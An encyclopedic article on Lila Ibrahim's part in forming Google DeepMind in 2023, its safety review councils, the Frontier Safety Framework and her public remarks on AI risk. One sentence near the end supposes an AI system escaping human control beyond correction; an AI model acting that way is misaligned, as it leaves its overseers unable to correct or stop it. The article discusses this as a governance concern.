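# Lila Ibrahim's role in the 2023 merger that formed Google DeepMind

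## What did the April 2023 merger combine, and where did it leave Lila Ibrahim?

Google DeepMind is the Google division that develops the Gemini AI models. Google announced on 20 April 2023 that it was forming the division by merging DeepMind, a London laboratory it had bought in 2014, with Google Brain, a team within Google Research. Lila Ibrahim, an American engineer and technology executive, had been DeepMind's chief operating officer since 2018. She kept that post in the merged division until January 2026, when she became its chief AI readiness officer, a new job preparing institutions and the public for more capable AI.

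Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, announced the merger, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, took charge of the combined organization. They made most of the public statements about the merger. Ibrahim said much less on record, and most of what is known about her part comes from the post she held before and after.

### The two laboratories

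Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 with the long-term aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental tasks. By 2014 the company had venture money but no product that earned revenue, and it was spending millions a year on salaries and computing. Kahn (2023) argued in *The Google Brain-DeepMind merger is good for Google* that the founders had little choice but to sell. Google bought the company for a reported $650 million, outbidding Facebook.

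The lab specialised in reinforcement learning, in which a system takes actions, often in a game, and learns from the results how to earn the highest reward. Before the sale, DeepMind had trained a system to play Atari video games better than people after only a few hours. It later became famous for AlphaGo, which beat the world's best players of the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis ran the lab as a cross between a university and a start-up. He assigned teams to a few grand problems, moved staff towards whichever approach was making progress, and closed projects that missed their milestones.

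DeepMind also had unusual independence for a subsidiary. As part of the sale, its founders had negotiated for it to remain a separate company with its headquarters in London and its own leadership team and culture. Alphabet reported its costs under "Other Bets", the accounting category it also used for the self-driving car company Waymo. According to Kahn, DeepMind reportedly spent years seeking more independence through a deal that would have spun it out of Alphabet, at least in part, as a non-profit. The talks failed, and in 2021 DeepMind told its staff that it was giving them up. If they had succeeded, Google might have found it much harder to make the lab part of a Google division two years later.

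Google Brain never had that kind of separation. It was a team within Google Research at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, under Jeff Dean, a senior vice-president and one of the company's earliest employees. It was already running when Google bought DeepMind. Google's co-founder Larry Page had recruited the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to it, along with two of Hinton's students, including Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI. Brain worked mainly on computer vision and language, and did relatively little reinforcement learning. Its systems learned from stored data, with or without human labels. Its researchers largely chose their own projects, much as scientists once did at Bell Labs.

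The best-known product of Google's side of the merger is the transformer, the neural-network design behind large language models. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, credited it to Google Research and noted that it powered both Google's chatbot, Bard, and OpenAI's ChatGPT. They wrote that people inside Google typically saw DeepMind as a group whose ideas might have no direct use in Google's products. That view was a little unfair, because by 2018 DeepMind's research had already improved the speech of Google's voice assistant and cut power use in the company's data centres.

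### Why Google joined them

The division of labour between the labs made sense in 2014 but much less by 2022. DeepMind had moved into vision and language, Brain's established fields, and the labs were duplicating each other's work. Each had a large language model (Brain's PaLM and DeepMind's Gopher) and a chatbot system (Brain's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow). Such models need enormous amounts of data-centre time, which the labs had been quarrelling over for years. Kahn recalled that at an AI conference in 2018, two DeepMind employees asked some Brain researchers why they had not tried an obvious extension of their method. One replied that they would have if DeepMind had not been hogging the computing power.

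Google did not act on the duplication until competition increased. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its partner Microsoft began putting the same kind of technology into its products. Kahn described the contest as potentially existential for Google because it threatened search, the company's main source of revenue and profit. Alba and Love, reporting on the day of the announcement, also treated the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind. Alphabet had taken a first step in February 2023, about two months before the merger, when it said it would move DeepMind out of "Other Bets" and into its corporate costs because other parts of the business were now using the lab's technology.

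Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Brain's AI ethics team until Google fired her, wrote on Twitter that she felt the merger was partly a way to mask how many people had left Brain. Mitchell had reason to think badly of the company, but Brain had lost a number of prominent researchers since 2021. Kahn reported that some of them left demoralised after Google fired Mitchell and her co-lead, Timnit Gebru. Others complained privately of bureaucracy and of a caution that kept research from reaching products.

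Kahn thought the merger made business sense for Google but was possibly bad for everyone else. He worried that Google would cut back on scientific work unrelated to its business, such as AlphaFold, which DeepMind had given away. He also worried about pace. Hassabis had said publicly that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things" with AI, but he would now run a unit whose parent company badly needed to move fast. Alba and Love gave some support to this second worry, reporting that Google employees had told Bloomberg the company was already making compromises on misinformation and other harms to catch up with ChatGPT.

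### The announcement of 20 April 2023

Pichai and Hassabis each wrote a note to staff, and the company published both online the same day, Pichai's on Google's blog and Hassabis's on Google DeepMind's website (2023). Neither man mentioned ChatGPT, OpenAI or Microsoft. Pichai wrote that progress was faster than ever, and that one team backed by Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate" the company's work. Hassabis asked for greater speed, closer collaboration, better execution and simpler decision-making.

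Pichai and Hassabis also presented the merger as a gain for safety. Pichai promised a unit that would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis wrote that building general AI safely means solving some of the hardest scientific and engineering problems of the time, and that the labs needed to work faster to do so. That position can be defended, but neither executive explained how quicker and simpler decisions would make the systems safer. Neither mentioned a body that would review the new unit's work for possible harm, a job that now belongs to Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. Pichai listed one part of the safety work, research on "responsible AI", among the continuing subjects of Google Research, which remained a separate organisation.

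Most of the detail in the two notes concerned people and their posts.

| Executive | Post from April 2023 | Reporting line or duties |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Leads development of Google's most capable general AI systems |
| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist of Google | Reports to Pichai; serves both Google DeepMind and Google Research |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Head of research leadership at Google DeepMind | Also leads the new Scientific Board |
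| Zoubin Ghahramani | Member of the research leadership team | Reports to Kavukcuoglu |
| Eli Collins | Vice-president of product | Joins Hassabis's leadership team |
| James Manyika | Head of Google Research | Keeps his existing technology and society teams |

Dean's move was the most delicate of these. Pichai called the chief scientist's job an "elevated role" and gave Dean the most important technical projects, beginning with a series of powerful multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text. Two people familiar with the matter told Alba and Love that Dean was also leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. The two accounts are compatible, and together they mean that Dean, Brain's former chief, kept a say over the direction of research while Hassabis led the organisation. He did so until August 2026, when Pichai announced new roles for him and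 Kavukcuoglu in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

The announcement introduced one new governing body, the Scientific Board, which Hassabis said would oversee the unit's research progress and direction. Kavukcuoglu would chair it, and its members would come from across the merging organisations. Hassabis, Dean, Kavukcuoglu, Ghahramani and Legg, all scientists, were to decide its membership over the following days. Hassabis's description did not give the board a duty to review safety or ethics.

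SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023) described the leadership as a team of executives from both sides. The merger also took in slightly more than the two labs. A year later, Google's *Building for our AI future* described the unit as Brain, DeepMind and "other researchers" working on increasingly capable and general AI.

### Ibrahim's position

Neither Hassabis nor Pichai mentioned Ibrahim in his note, though Hassabis named the people joining his leadership team and those choosing the Scientific Board. Most likely, she was left out because both men were announcing changes and her post did not change. She was already DeepMind's COO, and she kept that role in the merged unit.

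The omission bears on who planned the merger, or at least on who got public credit for it. Hassabis wrote that he, Pichai, Dean and Manyika had built "a fantastic partnership" while coordinating their efforts over the preceding months, but he did not include Ibrahim. He also told employees that they would have many questions about what the new unit meant for their teams, and promised answers as quickly as possible. Answering such questions is ordinary work for a chief operating officer, so Ibrahim probably did some of it, but Hassabis did not say who would answer them.

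Before joining DeepMind, Ibrahim earned a degree in electrical engineering from Purdue University in 1993 and went to work for the chipmaker Intel as a microprocessor designer and programmer. She later became chief of staff to Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett. Purdue University's *Lila Ibrahim* lists her in that role from 2004 to 2007 and then as running Intel's education platform group until 2010. She then became chief of staff to the investor John Doerr at the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins. From August 2013 to November 2017 she worked at Coursera, an online education company, first as president and then as COO.

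Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*, reported that Ibrahim had no formal background in AI and spent more than 50 hours in interviews for the DeepMind job in 2017. But she had experience running a young technology company while it grew, and DeepMind was growing quickly. By the time it hired her as its first COO, it had more than 700 employees in four research labs, with one division for pure research and another for applications, particularly in health, according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind hires Lila Ibrahim as first chief operating officer* (2018).

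Hassabis (2018), in *Our first COO Lila Ibrahim takes DeepMind to the next level*, wrote that Ibrahim would work with him to "design, build and manage our next phase of growth". He praised her organisational and technical experience and her commitment to social impact. He did not put safety, ethics or policy in her charge, although DeepMind had launched a major initiative on AI safety and ethics within the previous year. Ibrahim herself raised ethics in a short statement that Hassabis included. She singled out the team's "strong commitment to ethics and values" and said she looked forward to leading DeepMind's growth alongside him.

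It is unclear when, or how formally, Google confirmed her as COO of the merged unit. TNW's *Inside Google DeepMind’s approach to AI safety* (2023) gave her that title on 9 June, seven weeks after the announcement. She has the same title in the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction that more than 350 people signed in May 2023. The list does not show when anyone entered her title, so the June article is firmer evidence. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2023* (2023) also lists her as COO of Google DeepMind. In August 2026, TIME's *Lila Ibrahim* (2026) counted her time as COO as a single stretch of nearly eight years, which is consistent with her keeping the role through the merger.

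Before the April 2023 merger, Ibrahim was COO of a separate company whose leaders had tried to loosen its ties to Google. She stayed on as COO, but of a Google unit with a vice-president of product on its leadership team and an explicit duty to supply research for Google's products. Her responsibilities had also come to cover much more than growth. The World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Lila Ibrahim*, lists her functions at Google DeepMind as operations, governance and ethics, policy, communications, and people and culture. The Milken Institute's *Lila Ibrahim*, which dates from after TIME's 2023 list, also includes ethics and responsibility, communications and government relations, but it adds legal affairs, partnerships and social impact and leaves out operations and personnel. The lists may differ because her duties changed, or only because the two speaker biographies were written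 differently.

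## How were the responsibility and governance functions carried into Google DeepMind?

Before the merger, DeepMind had its own committee to review the ethics and safety of its work. Google DeepMind appears to have kept that committee under a new name, the Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC), with Ibrahim as co-chair. Google's AI Principles replaced DeepMind's own as the basis for reviews, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build weapons.

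### Review at DeepMind before the merger

Seven months before the merger, Ibrahim and four colleagues published *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022), an account of how DeepMind reviewed its research. It described an Institutional Review Committee that met every two weeks to consider projects, papers and collaborations. The committee's rotating members included machine-learning researchers, ethicists, safety specialists, engineers, security experts and policy staff. They looked for ways to widen a project's benefits, suggested work that researchers should change or slow down, and identified projects that needed advice from outside the company. The account did not claim that the committee could stop a project, and it gave no example of a project the committee had slowed.

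Their worked example was AlphaFold. In 2020, while preparing for a biennial contest in predicting protein shapes, the team realised that the system might solve the problem. Staff then had to decide how to release it. Much of what they needed to know was outside their expertise, so they consulted more than 30 specialists in biology, biosecurity, bioethics, human rights and other fields.

DeepMind was initially cautious about the risk that someone might use AlphaFold to do harm. Outside experts persuaded the company that the system would not make this meaningfully easier because so many practical barriers remained, and many of the experts argued for free and wide access. DeepMind had also considered leaving out predictions in which AlphaFold had low confidence. Experimental biologists wanted to know how far to trust each part of a structure, and the experts convinced the company to publish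 these predictions with clear labels. The low-confidence predictions were also useful because, as TNW explained, low confidence is often a sign that a protein has no fixed shape.

The committee then endorsed a set of releases. DeepMind published two papers in *Nature*, released the system's code, and put its predictions in a free public database with the European Bioinformatics Institute. The database had grown to more than 200 million structures by September 2022. On the experts' advice, the company also formed partnerships with groups working on neglected diseases.

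The case is good evidence that DeepMind listened to outsiders, but it was a fairly easy test of the committee. Most of the advice favoured publishing more, which suited a laboratory that wanted scientific recognition and had no AlphaFold product to protect. Advice to withhold a commercially important system would have been a harder test, but the authors did not describe such a case.

### The Responsibility and Safety Council

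The review committee survived the merger. In June 2023 Ibrahim told TNW about an internal committee with the same mix of professions and much the same job. By October it was probably called the RSC. Google DeepMind wrote in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) that the RSC had been holding regular review meetings for more than five years, so the council must date from 2018 or earlier, well before the merger. It is unclear whether the company ever announced a change of name, but DeepMind is unlikely to have run two bodies with nearly the same duties.

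The document is the fullest early description of review in the merged unit. The British technology secretary had asked for it ahead of the government's AI Safety Summit. Google DeepMind was one of six companies to publish such policies, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

A Responsible Development and Innovation team first considered whether a new or updated model might pose ethical or safety risks. If so, the team worked with the model's developers on an Ethics and Safety Assessment, a standard document that set out the risks, benefits and planned safeguards and was revised as the model developed. Leading models also went through tests, which at the time covered harmful content and fairness for language models. The RSC used the assessment and test results to recommend whether to proceed with developing or releasing the model, and on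 what conditions. Its reviews could also lead to new safeguards, and Google DeepMind gave the example of SynthID, its watermark for AI-generated content.

The company now described the council's members as a rotating group of senior leaders chosen to represent different teams and functions. In 2022 Ibrahim and her co-authors had emphasised the members' disciplines and had not mentioned rank. Both descriptions could fit the same people. If the membership did change, the council probably gained authority over project teams, but it also drew more of its members from the people responsible for finishing models.

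Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* that reviews of early models handling both images and text had exposed a lack of good ways to measure bias across different kinds of input and output. Google DeepMind's researchers then adopted some existing tests and developed new ones.

*Imagen 3* (2024), a technical report on an image generator, gives a better idea of the evidence before the council. A team separate from the developers asked the model for 100 images of people in each of 140 professions. The images tended towards lighter skin and male faces, though less than those of the model's predecessor. The share of faces in the lightest group of skin tones fell from 71% to 59%, and the share that looked female rose from 30% to 36%. Google DeepMind released the model, so its reviewers apparently accepted that the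 bias had been reduced but not eliminated.

Whether the RSC can block a release is much harder to establish. In October 2023, Google DeepMind said only that the council made recommendations. In August 2024, *Imagen 3* stated that the council reviewed a model before launch "to make release decisions", which suggests it had authority over releases. A year later, *Gemini 2.5* (2025) used weaker language, saying that the council gave guidance during development and informed release decisions. Google (2026) then said that a different body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, approves model releases.

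The Imagen wording is the exception. Together, these descriptions suggest that the council was advisory and that its advice carried weight because of who sat on it. Google DeepMind has not published the council's decisions, so outsiders cannot tell how often it objected to a project or what happened when it did.

Ibrahim's leadership of the council is better documented, at least for recent years. In April 2025, *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) identified her as co-chair with Helen King, then Google DeepMind's senior director of responsibility. It is unclear when Ibrahim became co-chair. A later version of the company's *Responsibility & Safety* web page lists King as a vice-president. According to that page, the council evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles and advises the teams behind the most important work.

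### The AGI Safety Council

A separate group, the AGI Safety Council, deals with extreme risks from future AI systems. Legg, now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, leads it. Dragan and colleagues wrote that the council analyses the risks of AGI, recommends safety measures and works closely with the RSC. Weidinger and colleagues had described the same division of labour a year earlier, citing a 2023 company document, so the council probably existed by the end of that year. Its job differs from that of the Scientific Board, which oversees research.

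Google DeepMind was also working on formal rules for dangerous capabilities. In its summit submission, it considered sorting models into risk categories before training, applying safeguards to match each category, and letting an expert committee relax those safeguards if later tests justified it. In May 2024, it published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds called critical capability levels. A model reaches one when it could, for example, give significant help with a major cyberattack.

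*Gemini 2.5* shows how the framework works in practice. Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reach any critical level, but it crossed an early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks after solving six of twelve challenges aimed at experienced security professionals. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. This procedure is more exact than any DeepMind described in 2022, because the company set the threshold before it had the result. But the company itself chose the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided how to respond to the scores.

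### Google's own reviewers

Other groups at Google reviewed AI work alongside the RSC. According to *Gemini* (2023), Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team wrote the assessment of the first Gemini models and the RSC reviewed it, while Google's AI Principles team examined products that used the models, such as the Gemini Advanced chatbot, before launch. Google also had a Responsible AI Council of senior executives for new and high-risk questions, and some parts of the company, including its cloud business, had their own review processes.

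Google broke up one of its main review teams early in 2024. The Responsible Innovation team, in the compliance office of Google's global affairs division, checked internal projects against the AI Principles. It had carried out more than 500 reviews the previous year, including one of the Bard chatbot, according to a *Wired* report excerpted by OODA Loop. Its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, suddenly left that role in January. Google then moved 90% of the team to its Trust and Safety group, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. A Google spokesperson told *Wired* that the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, and some employees doubted the claim.

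In April 2024 Pichai announced that the responsible AI research teams he had left in Google Research at the time of the merger would move to Google DeepMind. In a note to staff, which Google published, he wrote that he wanted them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". He said that other responsibility teams had moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was spending more on testing, and that the new arrangement made it clearer who was accountable at each stage.

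There is a good case for Pichai's reasoning, because researchers who find a fault while a model is still in training can do more about it than reviewers who first see a finished product. But the researchers lost some independence, since they now worked in the same unit as the people whose models they studied. Pichai did not mention Ibrahim or say who would lead the transferred teams. Her responsibility for ethics makes her a likely candidate, but it does not establish that she led them. In September 2026 Google moved a responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) had reported the plan in August.

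### From the Operating Principles to the AI Principles

DeepMind's review committee worked alongside a set of Operating Principles, which recorded what the laboratory promised to do and what it would refuse. The published version had ten points. Six were commitments:

- social benefit
- scientific excellence and integrity
- safety and ethics
- accountability to people
- sharing knowledge responsibly
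- diversity, equity and inclusion

The other four ruled out weapons, surveillance that breaks international norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights.

Kavukcuoglu and colleagues wrote that these principles had been central to DeepMind's decisions since its founding, and that they suited a research company and were consistent with Google's AI Principles. The four refusals closely match those in the AI Principles, which Google issued in 2018, eight years after DeepMind began. DeepMind may have held similar views from the start, but by 2022 its published limits were essentially Google's. Its positive commitments differed more from Google's, which, for example, covered privacy and unfair bias and had no separate point on sharing knowledge.

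Ibrahim was still citing the Operating Principles in June 2023, when she told TNW that they also committed the lab to putting widespread benefit first. By October, Google DeepMind was saying that Google's AI Principles guided which projects it would and would not pursue, and that the RSC's task was to uphold them. It is unclear whether the company formally retired the Operating Principles. At first the switch made little practical difference, because the two sets of principles ruled out very similar work. But it meant Google could change the limits on Google DeepMind's work by rewriting a single company-wide document.

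On 4 February 2025, Google replaced its 2018 AI principles with three broad headings: bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. It removed the list of applications it would not pursue, which had included weapons, and instead promised human oversight, due diligence and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Hassabis and Manyika announced the revision on the company's blog. They argued that democracies should lead AI development amid global competition, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. Ibrahim did not co-write the post.

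Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google Brain, told Bloomberg that Google would now probably work on technology that can kill people. Human Rights Watch objected that AI makes it harder to hold anyone accountable for battlefield decisions, and argued that the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace regulation.

The argument about voluntary principles is harder to answer. The RSC could have rejected a weapons project simply by citing the rule in the 2018 text, but under the new text its members would have to argue that the particular project lacked proper oversight or broke international law. As recently as September 2024, Belias had listed pledges against using the company's technology for lethal autonomous weapons in a Google DeepMind presentation, *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI*. Those pledges were separate from the AI Principles, and Google's revision did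 not settle whether they still applied.

### Ibrahim's remit as chief operating officer

The official lists of Ibrahim's duties differ, and most are undated, but their wording gives some clues to their order. The World Economic Forum profile was still online in November 2025, but its text is probably from 2023 or adapted from something older. It lists Ibrahim as chairing "DeepMind's" responsibility initiatives and describes the company's aim as solving intelligence "to advance science and benefit humanity". DeepMind used that wording in 2022, and Google DeepMind had adopted a different version by October 2023. A biography for the ASU+GSV Summit, an education conference, uses the merged unit's name but lists no honour later than 2021, which also suggests a date of 2023.

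Later evidence includes Ibrahim's own account, given in an interview for the 2025 Masters of Scale podcast episode *How Google DeepMind is building AI that can help humanity*.

| Date | Source | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | TNW | Business operations and growth, with a strong focus on building AI responsibly |
| Probably 2023 | World Economic Forum | Operations, governance and ethics, policy, communications, people and culture |
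| Probably 2023 | ASU+GSV Summit | How the organisation operates, builds responsibly and deals with the outside world |
| 2025 | Milken Institute | Partnerships, social impact, external affairs, ethics and responsibility, legal, communications, government relations |
| 2025 | Masters of Scale, in Ibrahim's words | Central operations, responsibility and frontier safety, external engagement including policy and social impact |

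Going by these dates, people and culture left the list between 2023 and 2025, while legal affairs and partnerships joined it. People and culture may have been dropped because a division of Google needs less personnel management of its own than a separate company does. Government relations first appears in 2025, although it may only be a new label for the policy work she already had. Operations is missing from the Milken list, but Ibrahim told Masters of Scale that she oversaw all central operations, so the omission is weak evidence that she had given up that role.

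Frontier safety is the most important addition. Ibrahim said that she oversaw "all of our responsibility and frontier safety work", a much larger claim than appears in any of the biographies. Legg led the council on extreme risks, so she may have meant the staff and procedures behind the Frontier Safety Framework. She also described an interdisciplinary group, evidently the RSC, that saw all of the company's models and considered research areas while staff were still identifying them. Its members discussed with the researchers what might go right or wrong.

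In the same answer about her job, Ibrahim said that her central operations covered how the company organised itself to deliver research and products to the market. By 2025 she was responsible both for helping models reach the public and for the review of whether they should. An executive with both duties can get safety work staff and attention early, when it is easiest to act on, but she also has a reason to want the launch to go ahead.

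## What has Ibrahim said about the merger and about developing AI safely?

Ibrahim has said very little in public about the merger, and she does not appear to have said whether it made AI development safer. Her general views on safety are much better documented, and they changed little between 2023 and 2026. She thinks a company should consider harm from the start of a project while pursuing the benefits, and correct its mistakes quickly. This approach is sensible for ordinary faults, but less convincing where safety work would delay a launch or where nobody could undo the harm.

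### The merger itself

Ibrahim's clearest comment came eighteen months after the announcement, in Business Insider's *Lila Ibrahim helps run Google's AI 'engine room'* (2024), where she described the merged unit as "the engine room of Google in the AI era". This was probably a company line, since McCracken (2024) also used "engine room" in *The Future According to Google*, a Fast Company article about Hassabis. The image suits a lab that now had to supply research for Google's products, because an engine room drives a ship that someone else steers, but it has nothing to do with safety.

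Business Insider also reported that she had led several internal projects to turn the lab's research into consumer products, and that fundamental research remained a priority for her. "We do believe there are more paths forward and more breakthroughs ahead," she said. Her comment only partly addresses Kahn's worry about science such as AlphaFold, because Ibrahim was probably talking about research towards more capable AI, which Google had strong reasons to fund.

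Ibrahim apparently also posted about the merger on LinkedIn in April 2023, but the wording is uncertain, so the post is weak evidence of what she thought.

In her 2025 interview with Masters of Scale, Ibrahim introduced her views on responsible AI with a short history of DeepMind that included its founding in 2010 and its sale to Google in 2014, but not the merger. She also said that her job had "evolved quite a lot" since she joined, but did not say whether the merger had changed it.

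Her interviewers may not have asked. Some of these appearances were partly promotional. TNW, for example, interviewed her by email and used the article to sell tickets to its conference, where she was due to speak the following week.

### Statements from 2023 and 2024

In May 2023, Ibrahim signed a Center for AI Safety statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Hassabis and Legg signed it too. Google had merged its AI labs less than six weeks earlier to develop AI faster.

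The two positions are compatible, though there is some tension between them. The statement does not call for a pause or propose any policy, so someone who wanted Google to develop AI quickly could sign it in good faith. For the same reason, her signature is weak evidence of what she wanted Google DeepMind to do differently.

She was more specific in June, when she described a four-part strategy to TNW: the scientific method, multidisciplinary teams, shared principles and advice from outside experts. She cited the review committee as an example of multidisciplinary teams and the Operating Principles as an example of shared principles.

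Ibrahim used "the scientific method" to mean testing hypotheses and submitting results to peer review. She thought this was the right approach because "the roadmap for building advanced intelligence is still unclear". That is a good reason to be careful, but peer reviewers judge whether a result is correct and rarely have a say in whether a company releases a product. Peer review also takes months, which is hard to reconcile with a merger meant to save time.

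The fourth part came from Ibrahim's concern about representation. AI systems have often reinforced bias against groups who are underrepresented in the training data and among the people who build the systems. DeepMind consulted specialists on bias, persuasion, biosecurity and model release, and spoke to affected communities. Ibrahim said their feedback helped the company "refine and retrain" its models for a wider range of people.

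The risks Ibrahim named to TNW were bias, safety and inequality. She did not name extinction, though "safety" could include it, and she had signed the statement on extinction risk only weeks earlier. Most of the strategy predated the merger. The committee, the principles and the AlphaFold consultation came from DeepMind, and she did not explain how the new unit would apply them to the former Brain teams.

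In late 2024 Ibrahim appeared with Kavukcuoglu, by then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, on a podcast made by the *Wall Street Journal*'s custom-content business. Mai (2024) summarised the episode in *Building AI that benefits humanity*, written for Google Cloud, where Mai worked in marketing. Kavukcuoglu said of the speed at which AI was spreading into products, "Sometimes, maybe it's too fast."

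Ibrahim said that computers and the internet needed hardware, infrastructure and policies before people could use them, whereas a new AI model is available around the world once a company releases it. She concluded that developers should consider whether communities are ready. She also said that AI requires "exceptional care" in how people build and use it. Neither executive proposed slower releases in the remarks Mai quoted.

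Two other appearances add little. A short CNN video from December 2024 covered how she weighed the risks and benefits of working on AI. In June 2025 she spoke at the London School of Economics. LSE's *Visions for the future with Lila Ibrahim* (2025) advertised the talk as a discussion of AI's "transformative potential".

### The 2025 interview

Ibrahim gave her fullest account of AI safety in July 2025, when the AI scientist and investor Rana el Kaliouby interviewed her for *Pioneers of AI*, a podcast from Masters of Scale.

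Ibrahim described the risks as a continuum, from near-term problems such as bias and misinformation, to the deliberate use of AI to do harm, to long-term questions about who controls an advanced system and whose values it follows. She said that Google DeepMind did both social and technical research on all of these. This range of risks was much wider than the one she gave TNW.

As an example, she said that when the company first demonstrated Astra, a prototype AI assistant, it also published a report on the ethics of advanced assistants. The company wanted people to have shared terms for discussing the opportunities and risks together.

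Earlier in the interview, El Kaliouby asked how developers could stop educational models from making things up, since children might rely on them. Ibrahim replied that developers have to consider this when they train a model, not only in the final tests. "I always say responsibility should never be a bolt-on," she told Masters of Scale. Her example was LearnLM, Google's AI for education, which the company developed with advice from teachers and learning specialists.

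She said that three decades in technology had taught her this. A model can reach millions of people in many countries at once, so a company has little time to correct a bad design before it spreads. Kavukcuoglu had made much the same argument on the earlier podcast, saying that engineers design aeroplanes and bridges to be safe from the beginning. In 2026 Ibrahim told TIME that responsibility and safety "can't be an afterthought".

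The principle of considering safety from the first day is sound, because a filter added just before launch can block some bad answers but leaves the underlying model unchanged. However, the principle only covers when safety work should start, and a team could follow it and still release its model too early.

Ibrahim said that AI "isn't perfect technology" and that problems may appear after release despite early work to catch them. She thought it important for the company to respond and learn quickly when they do, and compared this to kaizen, a Japanese idea of continuous learning and improvement.

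### The odds of extinction

In August 2026, Ibrahim discussed the likelihood of extinction with Royle, a journalist at Fortune. "It's not zero," Ibrahim said, but she would not give a figure because "anything beyond that is just me guessing." She attributed this reluctance to being an engineer.

Others have been more willing to guess. Royle noted that Geoffrey Hinton, who once worked at Google Brain, puts the odds of human extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly", which may include outcomes short of extinction.

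Ibrahim's caution is reasonable because nobody has a record of past cases to calculate the odds from. She was equally doubtful about optimistic predictions, such as Elon Musk's claim that money will not matter by 2036. "I don't think we can really predict what a future state looks like," she said.

But "not zero" is a very weak claim, because it covers both a one-in-a-billion chance and a one-in-five chance, which would justify very different policies. Engineers estimate the chance even of failures that have never happened, usually as a range with stated assumptions. Without even a rough range, it is hard to tell how much delay or expense she would accept to lower the risk.

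Her signature implies a stronger view, presumably that the risk is large enough to justify a major international effort. It makes little sense to rank a danger with nuclear war if its probability is negligible. She still stood by the warning three years later, telling Fortune it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk".

Ibrahim also said that during earlier waves of technology, including the internet and social media, "we" did not properly discuss the risks when making investment decisions. She had worked at a venture capital firm, so she was probably criticizing herself as well as her industry.

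### Safety when speed is the aim

Ibrahim told Royle that two questions keep her awake: whether the company is doing everything it can to reduce the risks, and whether it is doing everything it can to maximise the opportunity. She thinks the two "go hand in hand".

Making AI safer often makes it more useful too. An AI tutor that invents facts is both hazardous and a bad product, so improving its accuracy helps with both problems. With AlphaFold, outside advice on safety led DeepMind to release more.

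When safety work and a launch compete for the same staff, computing power or weeks, a company cannot do everything it can for both, and someone has to decide which takes priority. The merger made such conflicts more likely because its stated purpose was speed. Hassabis (2023) told staff that the new unit would get them to the future he described "faster". One commenter quoted that line and answered "Yikes" in *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk.

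By Ibrahim's account, Google DeepMind took care to present Astra's technology and its risks together. By contrast, Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google had published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, and that an AI governance expert found the report "meager" and "worrisome". Google may well have finished its tests before the launch and written them up later, but people outside the company had the model for weeks before they had the report.

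Her best reply is that neglecting the benefits is also dangerous. She told Royle that if people do nothing to reduce the risks "or to invest in the good things along the way", they will end up where they do not want to go. Delay does some harm if AI can help to cure diseases or forecast hurricanes. On this reading, she thinks a company always has a duty both to reduce the risks and to pursue the benefits, which is a more plausible view than that the two duties never conflict.

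This argument is a fair defence of developing AI, but it gives less support for developing it faster, because some of the benefits, such as those from AlphaFold, came from DeepMind before the merger. Ibrahim has not said publicly what should happen when a safety team needs another month and a competitor is about to launch.

### Correcting faults after release

Continuous correction works well for faults that are visible, limited and reversible. If an AI tutor explains fractions badly, teachers can report it, the company can retrain the model and the pupils can learn fractions properly. Some bias can be corrected in the same way, but the correction may come too late for someone a biased system has already rejected for a job.

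Correcting problems after they appear works poorly for the rest of her continuum. If someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, the company can block the next request but cannot undo the attack. If a system escapes human control, the company may not be able to correct it at all. Google DeepMind has acknowledged harms of this kind. In April 2025, Fortune reported on a 145-page paper in which the company warned of threats that could "permanently destroy humanity".

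Ibrahim's own remarks make it harder to decide which faults can wait until after release. If a new model reaches millions of people across the world at once, a serious fault can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects it. Her continuum from near-term to long-term risks does not help much with this decision, because a company needs to know which harms it could reverse, and misuse can be both near-term and irreversible.

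Ibrahim presented correction as the last stage, after safety research and the internal review of every model. She could therefore reasonably answer part of this by saying that the company should catch severe dangers before release and leave only smaller faults for later. The Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, works roughly this way. But she did not make this distinction in the interview or name a risk that should stop a release.

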